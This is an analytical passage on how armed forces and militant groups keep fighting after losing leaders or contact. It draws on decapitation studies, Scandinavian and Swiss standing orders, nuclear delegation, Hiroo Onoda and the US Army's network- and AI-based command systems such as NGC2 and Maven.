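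In all five cases, the units' behaviour fits the speaker's authority better than the condition of their communications. Announcements by the president and the foreign minister had little effect, while those by the supreme leader and the military took effect, though slowly in April. Communications were probably improving as well, since the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 16, 2026* (2026) describes the missile force using the ceasefire to rebuild its units. These five cases cannot separate the two explanations, but like the evidence from Venezuela, they support having a clear rule about who may call off the fighting.

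### Events since June

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June that was meant to end the war, but by the 28th each was accusing the other of violating it. According to Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026), the Guard announced on 8 July a joint missile and drone operation against US military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, after American strikes in response to attacks on tankers. If that description is accurate, the Guard was again combining different weapons in a single plan.

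By August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War was reporting that the war had resumed. Its *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) portrays Iran's attacks as operations with specific objectives, although Iran called them retaliation. It also reports that the armed forces were extensively reorganized, based on lessons from the wars of June 2025 and spring 2026. Attacks since the reorganization were carried out under a rebuilt command, so they reveal little about how units fight without one.

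The strait remained Iran's main source of leverage. In late September negotiators in New York were discussing a deal under which Iran would reopen it and the United States would lift its naval blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). They had not reached one by late November. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports an Iranian attack on Bahrain on 21 November that injured two people. The next day the Guard's navy said two tankers had struck mines on "unauthorized routes". In early December the talks remained stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the war's first weeks.

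## Statistical studies of groups and units that lost leaders

Iran and Venezuela are only two cases, so they cannot show how often a force outlasts its leaders. Political scientists have tried to measure this by counting how many armed groups kept fighting after an enemy killed or captured their leaders. The groups are terrorists and insurgents, not regular armies, and the researchers disagree about what the results mean.

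### Groups with and without their leaders

In 2009, the American political scientist Jenna Jordan published a study of 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist group lost a leader or another senior figure. She counted an incident as a success for the attacker only if the group was then inactive for two years. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, 17 per cent of the incidents met this test.

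Jordan also compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that never had. Her own summary, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, reports that 53 per cent of the first set collapsed, against 70 per cent of the second. She concluded that decapitation is ineffective and can even prolong a group's life. Large, old and religious groups held up best, and those that had been active for more than 40 years always survived. (Hezbollah was 42 when Israel killed Nasrallah.)

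This comparison is biased because groups that last longer have more chances to lose a leader. Suppose that 100 groups break up after a year and another 100 are still active after twenty. Each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its leader in any year, and the loss has no effect. About 10 of the short-lived groups and 88 of the long-lived ones will lose a leader. Only 10 per cent of the groups that lost leaders will have collapsed, against 88 per cent of the others, so losing a leader will seem to protect groups.

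Comparing groups of similar age removes some of this bias. When Jordan did so, decapitation was 7 per cent less effective than doing nothing against groups under 20 years old, compared with almost 20 per cent less effective across groups of all ages.

Two articles published in 2012 reached the opposite conclusion. One of them, Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and included 204 cases in which a government killed or captured a leader. It used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to test whether groups that had lost a leader were more likely to end than other groups still active in the same year. A group counts as intact until it loses its leader, which largely solves the problem with Jordan's comparison.

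Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasted. The effect was strongest in young groups. He estimated that the loss multiplies a group's risk of ending by

e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

where t is the group's age in years, starting from 0. The multiplier is 8.8 in the first year, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price thinks that the loss may make no difference after about twenty years, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain by then to rule that out.

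A group that is already failing may be more likely to lose its leader, perhaps because disillusioned members turn informer. Price therefore looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which have little to do with how the group is faring. These leaders' groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as others. This supports the view that losing a leader makes a group more likely to end, but the result rests on fewer than twenty deaths and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

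### Near misses as a control group

The other 2012 article, Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?*, takes a different approach to the same difficulty by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. Governments choose when to go after a leader. They may do it when they are close to winning or when they are desperate, and in either case what happens next may have little to do with the leader's death. But a government that tried to kill a leader and failed was probably in much the same position as one that succeeded, and the difference was often luck. Russian agents reportedly hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, who escaped because a change of plans put him in another car. Economists had already used failed assassinations of national leaders in this way.

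Johnston found 118 attempts on the top leaders of insurgencies in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. A successful attempt raised the chance that the campaign ended that year by 27 percentage points, and the chance of a government victory by 32 points. In an average year, about 9 per cent of campaigns ended, and governments won about 5 per cent of all campaigns.

A gap between successful and failed attempts could also appear if failed attempts backfired, for example by angering the population. Johnston checked this by comparing both with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. Successful attempts raised the chance of the campaign ending by about 28 percentage points, while failed ones had no clear effect.

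The evidence on violence is weaker. Johnston's simplest comparison shows no clear change in insurgent attacks after the loss of a leader. A decrease appears only when Johnston adjusts for the region and the type of attempt.

His method depends on success being mostly a matter of chance. Before the attempts, the campaigns where they succeeded and those where they failed were similar in wealth, type of government, terrain and size of army, though the governments that succeeded tended to have larger populations. But 64 per cent of raids succeeded, compared with only 29 per cent of bombings, and a government that can raid a leader's camp may already be winning in that area. Allowing for the type of attempt hardly changed the results, but such an adjustment cannot fully account for cases where a leader was easy to catch because his bodyguards were deserting.

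### Why the conclusions differ

The three studies asked different questions.

| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 losses of leaders and senior figures | 207 groups, with 204 losses of top leaders | 118 attempts on top leaders |
| Compared with | Groups that never lost a leader | Groups that had not yet lost a leader | Failed attempts |
| Outcome measured | Collapse of the group | Risk of ending, year by year | End of the campaign that year |
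| Main result | 53% collapsed, against 70% of the others | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end | 27 points more likely to end |

They also counted different groups. With a few exceptions, Price included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them deadly. This leaves out tiny groups that soon gave up on their own, whose inclusion would make groups with intact leadership look fragile. In his data, 71 per cent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with 58 per cent of the rest, the reverse of Jordan's pattern.

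Jordan (2012) reviews both articles in *Article Review 15*. She objects that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it. She also notes that near misses provide no evidence about groups that nobody targeted, and that insurgents and terrorists may respond differently.

Price and Johnston have the better evidence that losing a leader damages a group, but the damage usually did not end the group quickly. Of the 131 groups in Price's data that lost leaders, 40 ended within two years, and Johnston's estimates imply that roughly a third of campaigns ended in the year the leader was removed. The three studies largely agree that most groups kept fighting for at least a year or two.

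The studies agree less about which groups are most resilient. Jordan found religious groups hard to destroy by removing leaders, while Price found them easier to destroy this way than nationalist groups. Jordan and Price both found that older groups withstand the loss better, but Johnston estimated a larger effect for campaigns of more than ten years than for shorter ones, based on only 27 attempts.

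### Rules, local freedom and succession

Jordan attributes resilience partly to support from the local population and partly to bureaucracy, meaning a hierarchy, an administrative staff and written rules. Her later book, *Leadership Decapitation*, adds ideology as a third factor and covers more than 1,000 incidents involving 180 groups.

She thinks the hardest groups to weaken combine a firm hierarchy at the top with considerable freedom lower down. Her main example is Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement. Israel killed two of its top leaders in 2004, which disrupted the group for a while, but it won the Palestinian elections two years later. This combination of common rules and local freedom somewhat resembles mission command.

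Johnston doubts that decentralization helps, arguing that small cells which cannot safely meet or communicate will struggle to organize large attacks. Jordan replies, based on case studies, that a group which was decentralized before it lost its leader differs from one that splits up because of the loss. Price measured structure only by whether a group had one leader or several. He admits this measure is weak, and he found no clear difference between the two types. None of the three studies measured how much authority local commanders had.

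The Islamic State is the clearest example of a group that prepared for succession. Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the movement, describes its history in *No Silver Bullets*, a roundtable, introduced by Tankel, on Jordan's book. When an American strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006, the group replaced him with a little-known administrator. It then set qualifications for the post, so that followers would owe loyalty to whoever held it. After Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, the group did not reveal his successor's real name, but none of its branches abroad broke away.

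Whiteside agrees with Jordan's conclusion but not with her figures. Jordan counts five attacks by the group in 2006, using a standard database drawn largely from news reports. Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements the group issued that year, and more than 90 per cent of them claimed at least one attack. Errors of this size would make any study of attack rates in a large war unreliable, but researchers can much more easily establish whether a group still exists.

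Leaders also maintain relations with other groups. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, combined data on alliances with data on attacks on leaders and found that losing a leader can break an alliance. This could make the group more likely to end, since Price found that groups with allies were up to 52 per cent less likely to do so. Cooperation between neighbouring forces might also break down after the loss of a general if it depends on trust between their two commanders.

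### Subordinates with aims of their own

A group can survive the loss of its leader but stop doing what the leader wanted. Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal–agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who has somewhat different aims and whom the principal cannot always watch. Pay, punishment and supervision normally keep the agent roughly in line. If the principal dies or loses contact, the agent's own aims matter more.

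Abrahms and Potter apply this to attacks on civilians in *Explaining Terrorism*. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), such attacks tend to make governments less willing to give in, so it is puzzling that groups carry them out. Abrahms and Potter argue that low-level fighters have stronger incentives than their leaders to harm civilians, and do so when nobody can restrain them.

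They offer three kinds of evidence. Militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked centralized leadership. In *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, a talk on an earlier version of the work, Stam and Potter (2013) put the sample at over a hundred groups. They added that attacks on civilians were just as common when groups had leaders who could not get tactical instructions to the ranks. Cutting a leader off from the ranks may therefore increase attacks on civilians almost as much as killing the leader.

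The second part of *Explaining Terrorism* covers the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where groups became far less selective in their violence after drone strikes weakened their leadership. The third is a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group. Pressure on its leaders during the uprising that began in 2000 left junior members free to attack civilians, which they had already wanted to do. *Leadership matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) also links the targeted killing of leaders to more attacks on civilians.

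The comparison between groups is the weakest evidence, because groups with poor leadership may also have rougher recruits or worse discipline. The drone strikes are better evidence, since they changed the leadership of existing groups. But a group that has lost its most skilled planners may turn to markets because army bases have become too difficult to attack, even if its members' aims have not changed. The case study supports the explanation based on aims, though only for one group.

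An army can make up for lost skill with training, but different aims are harder to correct. Subordinates with different aims can also do harm, though Aghion and Tirole's model treats them as only less useful. An attack on civilians that strengthens the enemy's resolve hurts the dead leader's cause, as would an Iranian crew's strike on a mediator if the crew chose the target itself. In such cases the force would do better if the cut-off unit did nothing.

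### Applying the averages to an army

Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, points out that large samples show the average effect of decapitation, but not why a particular group is vulnerable to it. This problem is greater for an army trained in mission command, because such an army differs from nearly all the groups in the samples.

Most of the differences between terrorist groups and armies favour the army. Price argues that terrorist groups have unusual trouble replacing leaders because they are violent, secret and held together by belief. Their leaders avoid writing down procedures that the police might find, and some fear rivals too much to train a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, had prepared no successor, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group. An army has manuals, ranks and a legal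 rule of succession. Jordan associates these features with resilience, and an army has them to a much greater degree than Hamas does. An army that had to go into hiding would lose some of this advantage, because it would have the same reasons to avoid writing down its plans and to keep its units apart.

Soldiers in an army are probably also closer to their commanders in their aims. An army can select and train its soldiers, teach them the laws of war, and punish those who break them. *Militant Leadership and Terrorism in Armed Conflict* argues that formal military training makes the leaders of militant groups less willing to use terrorism. This suggests that training can affect restraint as well as skill, though it did not restrain Sigg's ambitious generals.

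The studies are least informative about the loss of a whole top layer of command. The 204 killings and captures in Price's study were spread over 131 groups and almost four decades, an average of fewer than two per group. In many of these cases, deputies survived and had time to choose a successor. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, al-Qaida took about six weeks to name a new leader. Unlike a network of hidden cells, an army holding a front against an attack cannot wait that long.

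## Standing orders for fighting on without a government

Mission command assumes that a superior stated an intent before losing contact with subordinates. But a surprise attack can come before anyone has stated one, and a captured government may issue orders under duress. In peacetime, several states have therefore told their soldiers, and sometimes their civilians, to fight an invader even if nobody is left to direct them.

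### Two forts on 9 April 1940

Germany attacked Denmark and Norway on the same morning in April 1940. Before dawn, German warships came up the fjord towards Oslo. Colonel Birger Eriksen, who commanded the Oscarsborg fortress, opened fire on his own authority and sank the leading ship, the cruiser *Blücher*. The sinking delayed the Germans and gave the Norwegian king and government a few hours to leave the capital. In Denmark, the Middelgrund fort outside Copenhagen did not fire.

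Høiback (2018), in *Å skyte eller ikke skyte* ("To shoot or not to shoot"), asks why the commanders behaved so differently. Neither country had given its officers much guidance. Both governments were officially neutral, but each leaned to one side. Denmark wanted to reassure Berlin, and Norway was determined never to fight alongside Germany. An order to treat British and German intruders differently would have ended the pretence of neutrality, so officers had to guess. Norway's foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, told a British envoy in 1939 that he knew how he would respond to a German attack but would tell no one. He did not tell the armed forces that Britain had promised to help. Eriksen acted well although his superiors had stated no intent, but a standing order should make the outcome depend less on who commands the fort.

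Elsewhere in Norway, many officers waited for orders that never came, and some gave up without a fight. The government had ordered a partial mobilization by post, which would have taken days. That evening Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, announced on the radio that he had formed a government and that the mobilization was cancelled. In Denmark, the actual government ordered its forces to stop fighting within hours of the invasion.

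### Orders to the armed forces

Norway issued its answer on 10 June 1949, as a royal resolution, which is a formal decision of the king and cabinet. It bound every officer and sergeant, and the army taught it to conscripts as well. Norwegians call it "the poster on the wall", because it hung in military offices throughout the Cold War. Its main provisions were:

- An armed attack means that foreign forces enter Norway without permission and either use force or clearly have hostile intentions.
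- An attack in an officer's area triggers mobilization there. If the king and government are dead, captured or otherwise unable to act, it triggers mobilization across the country.
- Any order to cancel the mobilization is false, even if it comes in the king's name.
- Resistance continues even if the situation looks hopeless and the enemy threatens to attack civilian targets.
- Officers must ignore an order to stop resisting if the king or government has fallen into enemy hands.
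- Those who have to retreat fight on elsewhere in Norway or abroad.

The directive replaces the commander's intent with a standing purpose, to keep fighting the invader. It mainly settles whether officers are allowed to start fighting, the question that paralysed officers in 1940. It gives no instructions for defending a particular town, and it cannot coordinate two brigades.

Denmark issued a similar order in 1952. Its central rule, as quoted by the broadcaster LBC, is that attacked forces must fight "without waiting for or seeking orders", even if their commanders do not know that a war has begun. The defence ministry confirmed in January 2026 that the order still applied, after Danish journalists asked about it while President Trump was threatening to take Greenland by force. Denmark's Arctic Command would assess whether a given situation was an attack, according to *Danish soldiers would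 shoot back if invaded, government confirms* (Brezar, 2026). That is sensible in Greenland, where American forces have a base and come and go legally, but it makes troops partly dependent on headquarters again, which the order was supposed to prevent.

Neither country has had to use its order against an invasion. Norway came closest in June 1968, when Soviet tanks and troops massed along its northern border. According to a possibly apocryphal story, the commander of the Norwegian garrison telephoned the defence minister to ask what to do if the Soviets crossed. The minister asked whether he had read the poster on the wall. The Soviet troops stood down after a few days.

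### Telling the public which messages are false

On 18 April 1940, nine days after the attack on Switzerland's fellow neutrals, the Swiss government (the Federal Council) and the army command issued a joint communiqué to civilians, as the Manawatu Standard's *Swiss to Fight* (1940) reported. Wiskemann's *Switzerland Waits* (1940) translates its key paragraph. If news spread by radio, leaflet or any other means cast doubt on the government's or the general staff's will to resist, people were to regard it "only as enemy propaganda".

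Wiskemann found that the Swiss were relieved, because they felt no government could give in after such an announcement. It also constrained the government itself, since a cabinet that later wanted to surrender would have had to persuade a population it had told not to believe news of a surrender.

On the evening of the announcement, a history professor named Karl Meyer pointed out that Germany might broadcast on a Swiss wavelength that France had invaded and that the Federal Council had asked German troops to help. People who believed this would not think that Switzerland had surrendered, but they would fight the French or welcome the Germans. The communiqué protected the decision to resist, but it gave people no way to check which army was the enemy.

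Then the Swiss president himself, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, confused the public with a radio address on 25 June 1940, after the fall of France, in which he spoke of a new European order, according to the Swiss Armed Forces' *Henri Guisan* (2019). A month later General Henri Guisan, the army's commander, summoned every commander ranked major or higher to a meadow above Lake Lucerne. He told them that the army would resist unconditionally and explained his plan to defend the Alps. Because he spoke in person, his officers could be sure who was giving the orders, but one air raid could have killed most of the army's leaders.

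Sweden gives its instruction to the public in a brochure that reaches millions of households. The government sent out the first edition, *If War Comes*, in 1943, and the current one is the fifth, according to the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war*. The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018) quotes that year's edition: "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." The current edition keeps this rule. The brochure is official advice from a civilian agency, so it lacks the legal force of Norway's directive.

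In 1943 Swedish radio went further and told civilians how to join the fighting. The Otago Daily Times' *In Case of Invasion* (1943) reports that they could volunteer with the nearest military unit or form partisan groups. In places the enemy had not yet occupied, they could also take up arms on their own initiative, without waiting to organize. This closely follows the Hague Regulations of 1907, which treat these civilians as lawful fighters if they carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war. Once the enemy occupies an area, civilians there need to belong to an organized group to fight lawfully.

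### Cells prepared for occupation

In the summer of 1940, when a German landing seemed likely, Colonel Colin Gubbins, who had just led raiding troops in Norway, set up the Auxiliary Units, a secret British force of about 3,500 men. Many were farmers and gamekeepers who could find their way around their own district in the dark. An officer picked a local leader, who recruited a patrol of perhaps four to eight men. Each patrol had a hidden underground base with explosives, weapons and around two weeks' food.

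If the Germans arrived, each patrol was to go underground, let them pass, and come out at night to destroy fuel dumps, railways and parked aircraft. Patrols had no radios and, like the cells of the reorganized Hezbollah, generally knew little about one another. Headquarters did not expect to speak to them again, so it settled each patrol's leader, supplies and type of target beforehand. It also had no way to call them off, but this mattered less than it would have in a long campaign, because few members expected to survive longer than their food.

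The Germans never landed, and Britain disbanded the units in 1944. The nearest thing to a test of such arrangements was a false alarm. On the evening of 7 September 1940, the army sent out the code word "Cromwell", meaning that an invasion was imminent. Some of the people with authority to act on the signal, including members of the Home Guard, the part-time volunteer force, thought it meant that the Germans had landed. Home Guard members rang church bells, the agreed signal for an invasion, and in a few places engineers blew up bridges.

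The Resistance Operating Concept is a modern plan for a longer struggle. US special operations officers in Europe developed it with partner countries after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the Swedish Defence University published it in 2019. It advises a threatened state to choose and vet resistance leaders in peacetime, divide them into small cells with few links between them, hide supplies, and pass laws that make their actions legitimate. It also calls for an underground to carry out sabotage and gather intelligence alongside the armed fighters, and a wider group of helpers to provide food, shelter and transport.

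Unlike the plan for the Auxiliary Units, the concept assumes that a government survives. It defines resistance as an effort led by a country's legal government, from exile if necessary, and calls for states to prepare that exile in advance. The cells may be out of touch for months, but somebody abroad can still speak for the country, deal with allies and eventually end the fighting. A state that lost its whole government in one night would have nobody to do this unless it had also named successors outside the country.

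Ukraine has tested some of this advice. Its law on national resistance took effect in January 2022, a few weeks before the invasion, and put the special operations forces in charge of resistance in occupied areas. In the southern city of Kherson, which Russia held from March to November that year, residents reported the positions of Russian troops and partisans attacked officials who worked for the occupiers. But Kyiv never fell, and the Ukrainian army was fighting its way towards Kherson. The experience supports the advice on cells and local help, but it provides no evidence about cells whose government has disappeared.

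### Always and never

The risks of advance permission are easiest to see with nuclear weapons, because a mistake with them can do far more damage than an infantry platoon that fights when it should have stopped. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, describes an "always/never" problem, in which leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off without an order. Many measures that help with one aim harm the other. For example, a lock that only a code from the president can open will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one if everybody who holds the code is dead.

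To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each commander with authority to retaliate has an even chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of using the weapons by mistake.

| Commanders with authority | At least one survives to retaliate | At least one mistake in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 3.9% |
| 30 | Practically 100% | 11% |

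Going from one commander to three makes retaliation far more likely, but going from ten to thirty makes it almost no likelier and nearly triples the risk of a mistake. The calculation treats mistakes as independent and spread evenly over the years, but real mistakes would probably cluster in a crisis, when several commanders might misread the same event.

The United States delegated this authority during the 1950s, when Soviet bombers could have reached Washington before the president made a decision. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without his specific consent. He extended the permission the next year, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had written instructions allowing them to retaliate if they could not find the president or had no time to reach him. Eisenhower worried that somebody further down the chain might do something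 foolish, and he kept the arrangement secret.

Standing orders can also stay in force after the reasoning behind them is out of date. Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 show that President Johnson's advisers had found a problem with the plan for an attack that left the president dead or missing. It called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked and even if the attack was conventional. Johnson changed the plan.

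Britain prepares for the same danger with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has killed both the prime minister and a secretly chosen deputy. The letter is in effect a commander's intent, for use only after the commander's death. The options are reportedly to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces, or to leave the decision to the captain. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

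No submarine captain has had to open a letter of last resort. He would first have to conclude that the British government no longer existed, and he would reportedly check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 was still broadcasting. The lack of a signal is dangerous evidence, because a broken aerial on the submarine can also cause it.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but apparently nobody had told the crew. The captain had a nuclear torpedo and, whatever his formal authority to use it, could not contact Moscow for orders. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready, before others, including a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Accounts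 differ on how close he came to firing.

### Hiroo Onoda

Troops under orders to fight on can also be hard to stop. In the best-known case, the Japanese intelligence officer Hiroo Onoda held out for 29 years on the Philippine island of Lubang, where he arrived in December 1944. His superiors ordered him to disrupt the airfield and lead guerrilla warfare, forbade him to kill himself, and promised that the army would come back for him however many years it took. He had trained at a school for secret warfare that taught its students to expect deception.

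American troops took the island within weeks, and Onoda went into the hills with three other soldiers. In late 1945 they found leaflets announcing that Japan had surrendered, including one with an order from the Japanese general in the Philippines. They examined the text and decided it was a trick because parts of it seemed wrong. One man walked away in 1949 and later gave himself up, which the others treated as a security risk. Search parties brought letters and photographs from their families. Onoda's brother called to him through a loudspeaker, but Onoda thought he was hearing a good impersonator working for the enemy.

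Onoda's reasoning made some sense. An enemy who wanted him to surrender would have dropped leaflets and forged letters, so leaflets and letters could not prove that the war was over. But he also explained away better evidence. The newspapers that searchers left behind described a busy and prosperous Japan. Onoda had learned that the Japanese would die to the last person before accepting defeat, so he took the country's prosperity as proof that the war was still on.

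Police killed Onoda's last companion in 1972. In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda answered that he would stop fighting only on orders from his superior. The Japanese government located Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, and flew him to Lubang. Taniguchi read out an order ending all combat activity, and Onoda unloaded his rifle. He and his companions had killed some 30 islanders, nearly all of them after the war had ended.

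Onoda passed the test of continued action as well as any soldier has, but his fighting had served no purpose since August 1945. His case is also very unusual. Japan had several million soldiers overseas when it surrendered, and almost all of them stopped fighting. The emperor announced the surrender on the radio himself and sent imperial princes to the army's headquarters in Manchuria, China and South-East Asia to confirm it. Most units still had a working chain of command to pass the order on, whereas Onoda had no commander nearby and nobody else he was prepared to believe.

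### How to call off such an order

An order that protects soldiers against forged cancellation also protects them against genuine cancellation. The instruments described above strike this balance at different points.

| Rule | Forged order to stop | Real order from a captured government | Real order from a free government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whatever looks official | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Norway's directive | Depends on spotting the forgery | Fight on | Stop |
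| Sweden's brochure, read literally | Fight on | Fight on | Fight on |
| Onoda's rule | Fight on | Fight on, unless his own superior brings it | Fight on, unless his own superior brings it |

The middle column matters because an authentic message can still be worthless. In June 1940 the presidium of the Norwegian parliament, under German pressure, declared that the government in exile had lost its authority. It also called on the king to accept a new administration, according to *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*, a history on the parliament's website. The king, who was in London, refused. Checking a code or signature would not have revealed the problem, because the presidium really had made the declaration. Under Norway's later rule, the test is whether the speakers are free, which an isolated sergeant may have no way of knowing.

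Sweden's rule is the easiest to follow, and nobody can get around it with a forgery. But if a free Swedish government ever negotiated an acceptable peace, it would have to convince people that a sentence it had printed millions of times no longer applied. Soldiers would probably obey their officers rather than the brochure, so the rule is likely to affect scattered civilians and cut-off units most, and they are the hardest to reach with a correction.

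Stricter checks help only if they are harder for a forger to pass than for the real sender. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forged order passes any one check 30 per cent of the time and a genuine one 80 per cent. Assume also that the checks are independent and that the unit stops fighting only if the order passes all of them.

| Checks required | Forged order passes | Genuine order passes | Forged, in five attempts | Genuine, in five attempts |
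|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 64% | 38% | 99% |
| 3 | 3% | 51% | 13% | 97% |

A single genuine order has only an even chance of passing three checks. But a government that keeps sending orders will almost certainly get one accepted, while a forger who tries as often will usually fail. Several demanding checks are therefore better than one easy check, provided the government keeps trying. The advantage disappears if the enemy has captured the codes, because every forgery then passes, or if the unit, like Onoda, believes that the enemy can fake anything.

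Meeting in person is the strongest check, and it was the only one that worked in Onoda's case. A phone or video call is weaker because a hostile AI could imitate a familiar voice or face. But meeting in person is slow, and the messenger may be acting under threat or have changed sides.

Conditions written into a standing order can limit its harm even if no further message arrives. Norway's ban on cancelling a mobilization reportedly applied until people had reached their assembly points. Before then they were easiest to deceive, because they were alone with a radio and had no officer who could check an order. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, required leaders to switch it on in a crisis, sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and contact with the top command to fail. According to most accounts, a small crew in a bunker then decided whether to launch. Loss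 of contact alone would not have been enough, a safeguard that B-59 lacked.

Time limits work better if they vary by action. Permission to strike another country, like the permission Iran is said to have delegated in advance, could lapse within days unless renewed. Permission to ambush occupying troops could last much longer, and the right to hide, gather information and protect civilians need not lapse at all. If an enemy cut communications, the force would then gradually shift to quieter resistance instead of stopping.

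All these remedies depend on people who can lawfully end the fighting and whom the fighters would recognize. Onoda's war ended because one major had survived and the government could find him. A resistance plan can rely less on any one person by naming several in advance, keeping them in different places, and making sure each cell knows at least one by sight. But the enemy can capture any of these people and force them to give the order to stop.

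## Command systems that depend on networks and AI

Norway's directive hung on office walls, where people could read it without electricity. The US Army, which teaches mission command, is now building a command system that depends on radios, satellites, servers and AI. The system's supporters expect subordinates to know more and therefore need fewer orders, but those subordinates may also find it harder to fight on if the system fails.

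### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's older command systems each handled one function, such as artillery, supply or airspace, and staff often moved information between them by hand. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) gives everyone from a soldier to a corps headquarters access to the same data. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines spending for Congress, describes four layers of NGC2.

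| Layer | What it provides | Requested for fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The programs soldiers and staff use, including a shared map | $215 million |
| Data | A common source of information, with AI services to analyse it | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Computers and storage, in the cloud and with the units | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios, satellite links and other means of moving data | $1,742 million |

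When a scout marks an enemy tank on a tablet, the tank should appear on the brigade's map and in the artillery's software without anyone re-entering the data. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counts more than 40 applications for tasks such as planning, drone operations and electronic warfare. Some use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to speed up intelligence and artillery work.

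In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers with the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. On the last day, 29 July, the Army announced that it was ready to extend the system across the force, starting with the headquarters of I Corps. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on a reporter's four days at the exercise, found that front-line troops valued the live location tracking and some of the AI applications but complained that hardware overheated and fairly often lost its connection. Officials said they might drop some components but did not name them.

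The GAO published its audit three weeks later. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it had no schedule showing which units would get the system each year and no estimate of the lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost over $1 billion. Officials expected to spend several billion dollars and equip two units each year, which would leave the Army slightly short of its goal. The Defense Department agreed to produce the schedule and the estimate.

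Congress's final version of the 2026 defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's funding until the Army supplied more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. In October 2026 the commander of I Corps said that the timing of NGC2's rollout depended on resources (Ceder 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Neighbouring divisions could therefore use different systems for years, and survivors from two of them might struggle to share a map.

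Another system, Maven, uses AI to find possible targets in images and other sensor data. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) reports that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. It has also become a general tool for analysing military data, replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month.

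### Splitting up the headquarters

Better links also let the Army break up its large headquarters. Army Doctrine Note 1-26, which Stenson presented in May 2026, explains how to replace a single static command post with a network of small nodes. Leaders have to manage eight connected factors, including mobility, dispersion and the radio and heat emissions that could reveal a node's position. According to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*, Army officials wrote that using the large posts of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars against a modern enemy would be "suicidal".

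In 2025 the 4th Infantry Division operated from three large command posts, mainly because its satellite dishes were there. By May 2026 its staff worked from camouflaged vehicles and small shelters spread over miles of Colorado. Major Dave Hickox's node passed targets to a cell that coordinated the division's strikes, and he could point only roughly to where that cell was. If an enemy destroyed one node, the others could route their messages around it.

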